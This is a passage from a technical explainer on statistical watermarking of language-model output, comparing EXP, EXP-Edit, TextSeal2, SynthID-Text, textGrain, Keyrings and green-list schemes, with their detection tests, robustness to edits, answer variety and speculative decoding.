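Edits are more likely to break long windows than short ones, so comparing the signal across window lengths shows how heavily a text was edited. *TextSeal2* describes a version that merges several keys with windows of different lengths, so that every token carries a trace of each key. If a fraction e of the tokens is replaced at random, the average excess under a key with window length h is proportional to (1 − e)^(h+1). The logarithm of the excess therefore falls linearly with h, with slope ln(1 − e).

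Suppose the excess is 0.30 for a key with a two-token window and 0.13 for one with a ten-token window. The ratio is 0.43, which equals (1 − e)^8, so the edit rate e is about 10%. This estimate doesn't require the original text.

*TextSeal2* watermarked 1,000 answers using six keys with windows of 2 to 10 tokens, then replaced 12% of the tokens. Pooling all the answers gave an estimate of 11.7% for the share replaced, but the median estimate from a single answer was 5.9%. When the true share was 5%, the pooled estimate was 4.5% and the median was 3.7%. The method is therefore better suited to a large collection than to one essay. The long windows also weaken detection. After 12% of tokens were replaced, the six-key version detected 33% of 200-token answers, compared with 58% for the usual three-token windows.

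### Paraphrase by a model

For the last column of the measurements above, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small public model, rewrote each answer. This removed the watermark for practical purposes, leaving only 3–7% of the answers detectable. That rate is still well above the 0.1% expected by chance, so some rewrites must have kept a few phrases intact.

With h = 3, a score survives only where the rewrite preserves four consecutive tokens. If a paraphrase kept each token with probability one half, independently of the others, about 6% of the scores would survive. The evidence in a 200-token answer would then be weaker than that from one unedited token. Real paraphrases keep words in clusters, which saves a few more scores, but they also change the word order, which loses others. No reasonable increase in text length makes up for the lost evidence.

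*TextSeal2* describes the result as expected for any scheme that marks individual tokens. Some other watermarks attach the signal to the meaning of a sentence, which a paraphrase should mostly preserve. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that these watermarks resist attack better, but left them out of their comparisons because they need an additional model to represent meaning and are harder to deploy.

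Because the watermark is this easy to remove and may also be possible to forge, neither a negative nor a positive result should count as proof on its own. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's textGrain report, told 樊 that a detection can only be a lead in tracing a text's origin.

### A fixed list instead of a window

Kuditipudi and colleagues replace the window with a secret list of random numbers, which also stops the damage from spreading. Their scheme, often called EXP-Edit, uses a list of L entries, each containing one number for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler starts at a random entry, moves forward one entry per token, and returns to the beginning when it reaches the end.

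If a token's random numbers don't depend on the tokens before it, replacing a token affects only that token's score. When 25% of the tokens are replaced, 75% of the scores are unaffected, compared with 32% when the previous three tokens seed the random numbers.

The detector still has no record of where in the list the answer began, and each deleted or inserted token shifts everything after it out of alignment. If a passage loses five tokens at evenly spaced places, it breaks into six pieces, each with a different offset. Sliding the text along the list can align only one piece at a time, about a sixth of the passage.

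The detector therefore aligns the text with the list by edit distance, the method spelling checkers use to compare words of different lengths. At each step it has three options:

- It pairs the next token with the next entry, at a cost of ln(1 − r), where r is that entry's number for the token. This is the usual score with a minus sign, so a low cost is evidence of the watermark.
- It skips an entry, at a cost of γ, to allow for a deleted token.
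- It skips a token, also at a cost of γ, to allow for an inserted one.

An alignment's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. To find the lowest-scoring alignment without trying every sequence of steps, the program fills in a table with one row per token and one column per entry, computing each cell from three neighbouring cells. It repeats this for every starting entry in the list and, if it compares blocks shorter than the whole text, for every block. The lowest score it finds is the test statistic.

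A small γ helps the detector recover from insertions and deletions, but it also makes unmarked text more likely to align well by chance, especially with a long list. Kuditipudi and colleagues tuned γ on a list of 256 entries and set it to zero for their experiments.

### The cost of alignment and its p-value

For a text of n tokens, a list of L entries and blocks of k tokens, the work is of order n·L·k². When one block covers the whole text, the work is about L·n². A 200-token text then takes about 10 million table cells with a list of 256 entries. It takes 1.6 billion with 40,000 entries, roughly the number needed for a 99% chance that two such answers don't overlap. The window-based detector computes about 200 keyed values for the same text.

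The lowest cost doesn't follow a Gamma distribution, because the detector has picked the best of many overlapping alignments. To get a p-value, it draws T new random lists, repeats the whole search with each, and computes

p = (1 + number of new lists with a cost at least as low) / (T + 1).

If the text is unmarked, the real list is one more random list, so its alignment cost is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 results. This permutation test is valid for any alignment rule and any text, including repetitive text. But p can't be lower than 1/(T + 1), so a p-value of one in a million requires at least 999,999 new lists, whereas the Gamma test computes it from a single formula.

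In most of their experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues saved time by computing the test statistic once for each of 5,000 human-written passages and comparing the watermarked texts' statistics with those values. The resulting p-values are valid for text that resembles the passages, so unlike those from the full permutation test, they depend on the passages used for calibration.

A longer list takes more computing time but reduces statistical power only slightly. Going from 64 to 4,096 entries creates 64 times as many opportunities for a chance match, which takes about ln 64 = 4.2 nats of additional evidence to offset. In the experiments, four to eight more tokens were enough.

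### What EXP-Edit achieved in 2023

The original tests used OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to continue news articles, with 500 texts per setting. With 35-token texts, the median p-value stayed at or below 0.01 after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. A median of 0.01 means that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches half of the texts. Alignment without skips did about as well as the edit-distance version against substitutions, but far worse against insertions and deletions.

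Kuditipudi and colleagues also translated the texts into French or Russian and back. After translation through French, the watermark remained detectable from 50 tokens, partly because the translations often kept whole phrases of the original. Translation through Russian weakened the watermark more, and only EXP-Edit still detected it reliably at a p-value of 0.05. The researchers looked at only a few of the translations, so some may have been too garbled to use.

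LLaMA-7B and OPT-1.3B wrote unusually unpredictable text. The tokens they chose had average probabilities of 0.41 and 0.33, compared with 0.72 for Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Even before any editing, only about a quarter of Alpaca's responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, had a p-value of 0.01 or less. The Alpaca result is the better guide to chatbots, whose text cannot realistically be detected from 35 tokens.

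Most later schemes, including SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, still derive their random numbers from a window of preceding tokens. The comparisons in *TextSeal2* include no scheme with a fixed list, so the 2023 results can't be ranked against the 2026 ones, which also come from different models and a false-positive rate ten times lower. The computation needed to search a long list is probably one reason large services preferred windows.

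### Traces in a model trained on marked text

A watermark can also survive distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student's output can carry the watermark even when it repeats none of the teacher's sentences. Sander and colleagues call a watermark radioactive if it passes to the student, and they demonstrate this for TextSeal with students trained on a teacher's reasoning traces. Other researchers have used radioactivity to look for copyrighted text or leaked test material in training data.

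The signal transfers because a fixed key repeats the same choices. A student trained on many weather texts from the plain EXP watermark learns that "overcast" almost always follows "was cold and", although the teacher's own probability for it was 0.3. The student then writes "overcast" using ordinary random numbers and no key, but the word still scores 1.61 under the teacher's key. An unbiased choice among the three words would average 1.01.

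Most of the student's behavior comes from other sources, so the trace is weaker than the original watermark. If the student follows the teacher's keyed choice 10% of the time and otherwise chooses independently of the key, its average excess is 0.078 per token instead of 0.78, assuming that next-token probabilities are as spread out as in the weather sentence. Detecting this with 90% probability at a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes about 3,200 scored tokens. If the student follows the keyed choice only 1% of the time, it takes about 310,000. An investigator with access to the student can generate more text, as long as it keeps producing new pairs of window and token.

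The student can learn the watermark's choices only for windows that appeared in its training data, so short windows, which recur often, should transfer more easily than long ones. A provider that has kept the answers it sold could score only the windows that occur in them, to exclude tokens that only add noise. It would also have to exclude phrases that the student copies from the prompt, because repeating watermarked text produces high scores even if the student never trained on such text.

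A positive result shows that the student's word choices are related to the key, but the developer may not have distilled the teacher on purpose, because watermarked answers on the web can enter a training set by accident.

The transfer also raises the false-positive rate of ordinary detection. A test with a stated false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 10% of the 200-token answers from the student with an excess of 0.078, although the teacher wrote none of them. The Gamma test's stated rate holds only for text that is independent of the keyed values, and training on watermarked text has made the student's answers depend on them indirectly.

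## Keeping answers varied and generation fast

With a fixed key, the plain EXP watermark always gives the same answer to the same prompt, even when a user presses "regenerate" or a different user sends the prompt. The prompt determines the first window and next-token distribution, which together determine the first token. That token then determines the next window and distribution, and so on until the answer ends.

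This effect can partly extend across different prompts. Chat software usually places the same formatting tokens just before every answer. With a short window, the first word of each answer therefore depends on the same keyed values, unless the sampler leaves the opening unmarked.

### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure variety with Self-BLEU. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words in one text also occur in another. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU over all pairs of answers generated from one prompt under one key. Identical answers score 1, or 100 on a percentage scale, and lower values mean more variety. Answers to the same question share words, so even ordinary sampling scores above zero. *TextSeal2* measured 44.8 on AIME problems without a watermark.

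Making answers more varied weakens the evidence for the watermark. Under a fixed key, answers can vary only in the entropy that the key leaves, and the evidence in a token is always less than the entropy the key removes. In the weather sentence, two ordinary answers choose the same word 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while two plain EXP answers with the same key always do. Every method of adding variety falls between these extremes and loses some evidence, but some methods lose much more than others for the same variety.

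### GumbelSoft

Fu and colleagues tried three remedies in 2024. The sampler can ignore the key at randomly chosen positions, or shift the list of keyed values by a random number of places for each answer. Their preferred method, GumbelSoft, draws the next token at random, favouring large values of ln p_v + G_v, instead of always choosing the largest. It turns these sums into probabilities with the softmax function at a temperature τ. At τ = 0 the method is the plain watermark.

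The experiment used Llama2-7b-chat, an early chat model from Meta, to generate 50 answers to each of 20 prompts. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 means detection is no better than chance.

| Method | Self-BLEU | AUROC at 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain rule | 1.000 | 0.908 |
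| Key ignored at 40% of positions | 0.691 | 0.810 |
| Keyed values shifted by up to 200 places | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.912 |

Random shifts do badly because the detector has to try every possible shift and keep the best score, which also raises the scores of unmarked texts.

GumbelSoft makes answers more varied, but it changes the model's probabilities. Drawing from the softmax is the same as adding fresh Gumbel noise, scaled by τ, to the keyed Gumbel noise. The sum does not follow the Gumbel distribution that the proof of the race requires. With τ = 0.5, if only two words are possible, one with probability 0.9 appears 87.3% of the time. The text becomes less predictable, which makes any watermark easier to detect. In the same experiment, perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 1.99 to 2.22. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary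 LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) also excludes GumbelSoft from the schemes that preserve each token's probability exactly.

### TextSeal's two keys

TextSeal adds variety without changing the token probabilities. Before each token, the sampler picks one of two secret keys at random, the second with probability α, and runs an ordinary race with it. Both races give each token its correct probability, so the mixture does too. If α is 1/2, two answers use the same key half the time. In the weather sentence, they then agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.38 = 69%.

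The second key also helps with repeated windows. When a window occurs a second time in an answer, the sampler can use the key it hasn't yet used for that window, so it needs unmarked random numbers only from the third occurrence onward.

The detector doesn't know which key produced which token. Sander and colleagues therefore compute a token's score under both keys and take the weighted average

s = (1 − α) s⁽¹⁾ + α s⁽²⁾.

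Suppose α is 1/2 and every position has two equally likely words. The key that produced the token gives an average score of 1.5, and the other key gives 1. Their mean is 1.25, so the excess over 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Averaging two independent scores also reduces the standard deviation, but only from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore drops by a factor of √2, from 0.5 to about 0.35. The required length varies with the inverse square of this ratio, so the text has to be about twice as long.

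### The Gaussian copula

A single key avoids this loss if the sampler blends each keyed value with fresh noise instead of choosing between keys. Gloaguen and colleagues obtained such a method from AI agents that they set to designing watermarks. It replaces r_v with

r̃_v = Φ( ρ Φ⁻¹(r_v) + √(1 − ρ²) η_v ),

and runs the usual race on r̃_v. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and η_v is a fresh standard normal number for each candidate. The function Φ⁻¹ turns the uniform keyed value into a normal number, and Φ turns the blend back into a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians call such a link between two variables a Gaussian copula.

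The blend has variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal, so r̃_v is exactly uniform and every token keeps its probability. GumbelSoft fails at this step because adding Gumbel variables doesn't produce another Gumbel variable.

The parameter ρ is the correlation between the keyed number and the number that enters the race. At ρ = 0 the key has no influence, and at ρ = 1 the sampler is the plain EXP watermark. Take the weather sentence with ρ = 0.9 and the same keyed values of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30. If the noise is 1.0 for "grey", −0.5 for "overcast" and 0.2 for "wet", the blended values are 0.75, 0.71 and 0.35. "Grey" finishes at 0.58 and "overcast" at 1.16, so "grey" wins. Over many answers under this key, "overcast" appears about 60% of the time, compared with every time under plain EXP and 30% of the time under ordinary sampling. "Grey" appears in nearly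 all the remaining answers.

The detector ignores the noise and scores the original r_v, so the Gamma test doesn't change. It doesn't need to know ρ either.

A fixed ρ removes about the same share of the entropy from most kinds of next-token distribution. According to *TextSeal2*, ρ values of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove about 30%, 50% and 70% of the entropy. The share is about 10 percentage points lower when the choice is between two equally likely words.

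TextSeal2 keeps TextSeal's two keys but merges them before the race. It converts both keyed values to normal numbers G⁽¹⁾ and G⁽²⁾ and uses

G* = (G⁽¹⁾ + G⁽²⁾)/√2

in place of Φ⁻¹(r_v). G* is again standard normal, so the two keys act as one virtual key that the detector can score at every token. A provider could publish one of the keys and let anyone run a weaker test. With ρ = 0.9, the public key alone detected 67% of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while both keys together detected about 91%. Merging four keys instead of two made no clear difference to the full test.

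### One hidden key per request

Another approach keeps a pool of L keys and picks one at random for each request. Within an answer, the sampler is plain EXP and loses no signal. The detector tries all L keys and divides its p-value cutoff by L. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments also proposed this method, calling it Channels.

The table gives each method's theoretical variety and required text length when two words are equally likely at every position. The middle column shows how often two answers that are identical so far have the same next word. The last column shows how many tokens are needed to detect 90% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

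| Sampler | Answers agree | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain EXP | 100% | 93 |
| Coin flip between two keys | 75% | 169 |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.84 | 75% | 128 |
| Pool of 64 keys | 51% | 146 |
| No watermark | 50% | not detectable |

At equal variety, the copula needs about a quarter less text than the coin flip. The pool looks better still when variety is measured by average Self-BLEU, but it repeats whole answers. One pair of answers in 64 is identical from start to finish, and the service can give at most 64 different answers to a prompt, however many people send it. If ordinary answers score 20 out of 100 on Self-BLEU, the identical pairs raise the average by only 1.25 points.

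Mistral's Keyrings builds on the same idea. It holds L keyrings of m keys each and draws one hidden keyring per request. Mistral tested 1, 4, 16 and 64 keyrings, with eight keys each in its main series. The method can also apply the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.95, so that requests using the same keyring can still get different answers. Mistral had the method's guarantees checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

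### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text uses what Park and colleagues describe as a knockout tournament instead of the exponential race. The sampler draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution with ordinary random numbers, and the same token can appear several times. The key and the window give every token a value of 0 or 1 in each of m rounds. In each round, the sampler pairs the candidates and advances the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

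With one round, suppose the key gives "overcast" a 1 and the other two words a 0. "Overcast" wins whenever it is among the two candidates drawn, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%. "Grey" falls from 50% to 35% and "wet" from 20% to 14%. In general, if a token has probability q_v before a round and value g_v in it, its probability afterwards is

q_v · (1 + g_v − μ), where μ = Σ q_w g_w.

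Programs use this formula instead of drawing candidates, since 30 rounds would need more than a billion of them. The tournament preserves each token's probability on average over keys, because g_v and μ both average 1/2 and cancel in the formula.

Two answers to the same prompt can differ because the drawn candidates differ. Each further round strengthens the key's influence and reduces variety, so m has the same function as ρ in the copula. The detector recomputes the keyed values of the text's tokens and checks whether more than half of them are 1.

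### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain sets the exchange between variety and evidence directly. A parameter β gives the largest share of each token's entropy that the key may remove. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, state the method as an optimisation problem. At each position the sampler takes these steps:

1. It uses the key and the window to divide the vocabulary into B blocks. The probability P_b of block b is the sum of its tokens' probabilities.
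2. It fills a table of B rows and m columns with keyed Gumbel values G_bj, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. It spreads the blocks' probabilities over the columns. The amount π(b, j) goes to block b in column j, each row must add up to P_b, and each column must add up to 1/m.
4. Among all such arrangements, it picks the one with the largest average Σ π(b, j) G_bj that stays within the entropy budget βH.
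5. It selects a column with the key, draws a block from that column with fresh random numbers, and then draws a token from that block according to the model's probabilities.

Step 3 is a transport problem, like deciding how much of each factory's output to send to each shop. The budget limits the mutual information between block and column, which measures how much knowing the column reduces uncertainty about the block.

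Suppose there are two columns and two blocks, each block with probability 0.5. One block contains "grey" and the other contains "overcast" and "wet". Without a budget, the best plan usually puts "grey" entirely in the column where its keyed value is relatively higher, and the other block in the other column. The selected column then determines whether the word is "grey". With β = 0.5, the key may remove only 0.51 of the sentence's 1.03 nats of entropy, so one column gives "grey" a probability of about 96% and the other gives it 4%. With β = 0.25, the probabilities are 84% and 16%. The two columns are equally likely, so the overall probability of "grey" remains 50%.

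For each token, the detector looks up the keyed value for the token's block and the selected column, and converts it into a number r between 0 and 1. It then sums −ln(1 − r) over the tokens, as in Aaronson's test.

Finding the best arrangement requires repeated calculations that can start only after the model has produced its probabilities. These calculations took 1.1 to 3.0 milliseconds per token in Meta's implementation, up to 6% of a 50-millisecond generation step, and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a stripped-down version. TextSeal2's corresponding step took 0.018 milliseconds, because a program can prepare the keyed values and the noise while the model is still computing.

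The extra optimisation seems to gain little. In *TextSeal2*'s calculations on 5,169 next-token distributions from a real model, the copula reached on average 97% of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio when the watermark was weak. On artificial distributions at ordinary strengths, it reached at least 90%.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found that, in theory, heavy editing can make textGrain undetectable where plain EXP remains detectable. In their analysis, the share of the watermark that survives editing shrinks as n^(−p), and the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one shrinks as n^(−q), where n is the text length. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain is detectable only if p + q < 1/2, while plain EXP is detectable under the weaker condition 2p + q < 1. For example, only EXP is detectable when p = 0.2 and q = 0.4. In a 10,000-token text, these values mean that about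 16% of the watermark scores survive and the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5%.

The practical gap is smaller than the theorem suggests. The theorem describes the limit of very long texts, and EXP reaches the larger region only with a better detector than Aaronson's sum, which also stops at p + q = 1/2. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another watermark that removes as little entropy as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the entropy budget doesn't explain the difference. They also show that letting the number of columns grow with the text enlarges textGrain's region.

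### Comparisons at equal variety

A fair comparison holds variety constant and then measures detection. For *TextSeal2*, Meta's researchers generated answers to ELI5 questions at several strengths of each watermark. They measured Self-BLEU on 100 questions with 32 answers each, then found each method's detection rate at TextSeal's Self-BLEU. They measured detection on 1,000 to 3,000 answers per setting, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives TextSeal2's lead in percentage points on 100-token answers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

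| Model | Lead over TextSeal | Lead over textGrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 (4 to 15) | 11 (4 to 17) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 (15 to 25) | 1 (−5 to 8) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 (3 to 12) | −5 (−10 to 0) |

The copula clearly improves on the coin flip, but whether it beats textGrain depends on the model and the measure of variety. On Qwen3.5-9B, textGrain was slightly ahead, with 66% against 62%, when variety was measured by counting distinct four-token sequences instead of by Self-BLEU. AutoMark's single-key copula matched TextSeal2 throughout, as expected, because the two samplers have the same distribution.

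At 200 tokens, the differences on Qwen3.5-9B were small. TextSeal2 and AutoMark's copula detected 91%, textGrain and SynthID-Text 89%, and TextSeal 81%. Gloaguen and colleagues also found the copula better than TextSeal's key switching on every measure when they kept the rest of the watermark the same.

Mistral measured its 91–95% detection rates for Keyrings (at 256 tokens and a 0.1% false-positive target) on its ML4 model, with and without the copula. It compared the schemes at settings that raised Self-BLEU by similar amounts, up to 3.3 points above unwatermarked text. Keyrings had higher detection rates than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 on ML4, and also on Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. These figures come from TextOrca, which needs more than the key, so they aren't comparable with Meta's key-only results above. Keyrings also had higher detection rates than TextSeal2 when Mistral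 scored both with TextOrca.

Each developer has so far ranked its own scheme first or level with the best. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID-Text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Meta's reimplementation of textGrain used 256 blocks and 256 columns, but OpenAI hadn't stated either number and may use other values. The most trustworthy result is that the coin flip ranks below the copula, because this has a mathematical explanation and a university group without a product also found it.

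### Speculative decoding

Large language models spend most of their generation time running the network, once per token. Speculative decoding reduces the number of runs. A small draft model proposes a block of tokens, and the large model, called the target, computes probabilities for all these positions in a single run. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that doesn't fit the target's probabilities, and replaces that one.

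Let q_v be the draft model's probability for token v and p_v the target model's probability. In the basic method, the software accepts a drafted token v with probability min(1, p_v/q_v). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is proportional to p_v − q_v wherever that difference is positive. If it accepts every drafted token, it samples one more token, called the bonus token, from the target model.

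Suppose the draft model gives "grey" 0.7, "overcast" 0.2 and "wet" 0.1, while the target has the usual 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software always accepts "overcast" and "wet", and accepts "grey" with probability 5/7, so it rejects 20% of drafts. The target gives "overcast" and "wet" each 0.1 more than the draft model does, so the software picks each as the replacement half the time. "Grey" then appears with probability 0.7 · 5/7 = 0.5, "overcast" with 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.3, and "wet" with 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.2, exactly as in the target's distribution.

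The drafts can carry the watermark if the draft model runs its race on the keyed values. Replacing a rejected draft word is harder. When the software rejects "grey", it can't run a new race between "overcast" and "wet" on their old keyed values. Both words have just lost to "grey", so their lanes are longer than usual, especially the lane for "overcast", which ran faster and still lost. In the example, "overcast" would win the new race only 45% of the time instead of 50%.

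Drawing the replacement with fresh random numbers avoids this bias, but the token then carries no watermark. TextSeal and SynthID-Text use a second key for replacements, which splits the signal between two keys. The loss affects much of the text, because every round of drafting ends with a replacement or a bonus token. In Meta's experiments, these tokens made up 37% of the output.

### The trade-off between strength and speed

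The software can also apply the acceptance test to watermarked probabilities. Given the key, plain EXP leaves the target only one possible token, so the software accepts the draft exactly when both models choose the same word. This retains the full watermark but lowers the acceptance rate. If both models run their races on the same keyed values, token v wins both with probability

1 / Σ max(p_w/p_v, q_w/q_v),

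where the sum runs over all tokens w. For the three weather words this gives 0.500, 0.194 and 0.100, a total of 79.4% instead of 80%.

The loss is small here, but no way of verifying watermarked probabilities can accept drafts more often than ordinary speculative sampling does without a watermark. For a fixed key, let p̃_v and q̃_v be the two models' watermarked probabilities for token v. A draft token is accepted with probability at most Σ min(p̃_v, q̃_v). Averaged over keys, p̃_v and q̃_v equal the original probabilities p_v and q_v, and the average of min(p̃_v, q̃_v) can't exceed min(p_v, q_v). The acceptance rate is therefore at most Σ min(p_v, q_v), the rate without a watermark. It is lower than this whenever some token is more likely under the watermarked target model than under the watermarked draft model for one key, and less likely for another.

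Hu and Huang (2024) showed in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models* that a provider could either keep the full watermark and accept fewer drafts, or keep the acceptance rate and weaken the watermark. He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* that this trade-off isn't absolute. They introduce a numerical measure of strength, which is highest when pseudorandom numbers completely determine the tokens. In their scheme, the detector estimates which key produced each token.

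### Reusing the race's leftovers

TextSeal2 generates a watermarked replacement using only the part of the original keyed values that the draft race hasn't revealed. In the race picture, token v has a lane of length E_v = −ln(r̃_v) and runs at speed q_v. If x wins at time τ, token v has covered τq_v and has E_v − τq_v left to run. These remaining lengths are as random as new lanes, which is also why AutoMark can continue an old race when a window recurs.

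To prove this, fix a winner x, a time t and a distance b_v for every other token. Token x wins at time t with every leftover above b_v exactly when x finishes at t and each other lane is longer than q_v t + b_v. The lanes are independent and exponential, so the probability density of this event is

q_x e^(−q_x t) · ∏ e^(−(q_v t + b_v)) = q_x · e^(−t) · ∏ e^(−b_v),

with both products over all tokens other than x. The exponents containing t add up to −t because the draft probabilities sum to 1. The result separates into one factor for the winner, one for the time and one for each leftover. Each leftover therefore exceeds b with probability e^(−b), just like a fresh exponential lane, and is independent of the winner, the winning time and the other leftovers.

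With no added noise, keyed values of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30 give "grey", "overcast" and "wet" lanes of length 0.51, 0.22 and 1.20. "Grey" wins the draft race at time 0.73, when "overcast" has 0.08 left and "wet" has 1.13. If the software rejects "grey", it races the other two over these remaining distances at their residual speeds of 0.5 each, and "overcast" wins this second race at time 0.15. Over all keys, each of the two wins half the time, as the residual distribution requires. The winner still tends to have a high keyed value, so the detector can score it like any other token.

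The full method also replaces the random acceptance test with a single race among all possible endings of the round, each running at a speed equal to its probability in ordinary speculative decoding. With a single draft, "overcast" as a replacement has speed 2/7 · 1/2 = 0.143 and would finish at 0.54. The candidates for the following position enter the race separately, at 5/7 of their target probabilities. If one of them finishes before 0.54, the method keeps "grey" and adds that candidate after it. Otherwise, the method replaces "grey" with "overcast".

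For longer drafts, TextSeal2 takes the speeds in its race from block verification, which judges the drafted tokens together and can keep a doubtful token if the tokens after it fit well. In its inventors' tests, block verification was 5–8% faster than testing the tokens one at a time. Since the new race reproduces the same probabilities, it keeps the same number of drafted tokens on average.

Discarded drafts still use up keyed values, because the sampler included their leftovers in the race. If a window from a discarded draft recurs in the text, the sampler must draw fresh numbers. In the experiments, this and ordinary repetition left 9% of TextSeal2's tokens unmarked, compared with 6% for AutoMark's copula.

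### Results with speculative decoding

*TextSeal2* compared the schemes on ELI5 answers from Qwen3.5-9B, with a 0.8-billion-parameter model writing eight drafts per round. The false-positive rate was 0.1%, and the detection rates are for settings with equal Self-BLEU. The last column shows the average number of tokens produced per run of the large model, which was 2.74 without a watermark.

| Scheme | Detected at 100 tokens | Detected at 200 tokens | Tokens per round |
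| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextSeal2 | 59% | 89% | 2.74 |
| textGrain, own method | 52% | 84% | 2.61 |
| TextSeal | 31% | 71% | 2.77 |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 31% | 67% | 2.75 |
| AutoMark's copula, second key | 25% | 60% | 2.73 |
| SynthID-Text | 17% | 50% | 2.75 |

The schemes that keep the acceptance rate but use a second key detect 50–71% of 200-token answers, while TextSeal2 detects 89%. AutoMark's copula detects 60%. It has the same sampler as TextSeal2 when there are no drafts, so the whole difference between the two comes from the reuse of leftovers. With AutoMark's copula, the last tokens of each round averaged a score of 0.84 under the key that produced the drafts. This is below the chance level of 1 because most of these tokens had just lost a race on that key's values. With TextSeal2, they averaged 1.34, almost as high as the 1.42 of the accepted drafts.

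textGrain's own method verifies the watermarked probabilities. It comes close to TextSeal2 in detection but produces 5% fewer tokens per round, the cost that Hu and Huang's analysis predicts. Its deficit of five points at 200 tokens could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 11 points behind to 1 point ahead. With four drafts per round, TextSeal2's lead was clearer, at 6 points. With 16 drafts it shrank to 1 point, while textGrain's loss of speed grew to about 6%.

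The order was the same for a second pair of models, in which Llama-3.2-1B drafted eight tokens per round for Llama-3.1-8B. TextSeal2 detected 81% of 200-token answers at 4.11 tokens per round, and textGrain's own method detected 79% at 3.88.

Tokens per round measure how many runs the large model needs, not how long a user waits. Meta's experimental program handled one answer at a time and was slower with speculative decoding than without it, so the researchers didn't report gains in actual running time. They did time the additional work. Computing the keyed values for the drafts took 2.4 milliseconds per token, although a better program could do this while the draft model is running. Choosing the end of the round took 0.33 milliseconds, slightly less than in ordinary block verification.

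## Comparison with green-list watermarks

The main alternative to EXP in the research literature changes the model's probabilities rather than its random numbers. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the key to colour every token in the vocabulary green or red before each choice, then make the green tokens more likely. The detector counts the green tokens in a text. A person writing without the key uses them about as often as chance predicts, while the watermarked model uses them more often.

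### Colouring the vocabulary

At each position, the sampler does the following:

1. It computes a seed from the key and the window, which in the original scheme is a single token.
2. It uses the seed to shuffle the vocabulary and puts a share γ of the tokens on the green list. The rest are red.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token with ordinary random numbers.

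Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by e^δ before rescaling. If the green tokens had a total probability of G, their new total is

e^δ G / (1 + (e^δ − 1)G),

the form that *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) uses.

Take the weather sentence with δ = 2, so that e^δ is 7.39, and suppose that "grey" is green while "overcast" and "wet" are red. The weight of "grey" rises from 0.50 to 3.69, the three weights now sum to 4.19, and "grey" ends up with a probability of 0.88. With γ = 0.5, there are eight equally likely ways to colour the three words:

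| Green words | "Grey" | "Overcast" | "Wet" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, or all three | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Grey" | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| "Overcast" | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| "Wet" | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| "Grey" and "overcast" | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| "Grey" and "wet" | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| "Overcast" and "wet" | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Average of all eight cases | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

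The last row shows the difference from EXP, whose probabilities, averaged over keys, match the model's 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The green list moves some probability from the most likely word to the others, so the text becomes slightly less predictable than unwatermarked text from the same model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a hard version that forbids red tokens altogether, which is what happens as δ grows without limit. Its weakness is that the model can't write even an obvious next word, such as "Obama" after "Barack", if that word is red.

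*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao et al., 2023) drops the window and uses the same green list at every position in every text.

### Counting green tokens

An unmarked token is green with probability γ. The number K of green tokens among n scored ones therefore follows a binomial distribution with mean γn and variance γ(1 − γ)n, as long as the detector counts each repeated pair of window and token only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the z-test:

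z = (K − γn)/√(γ(1 − γ)n).

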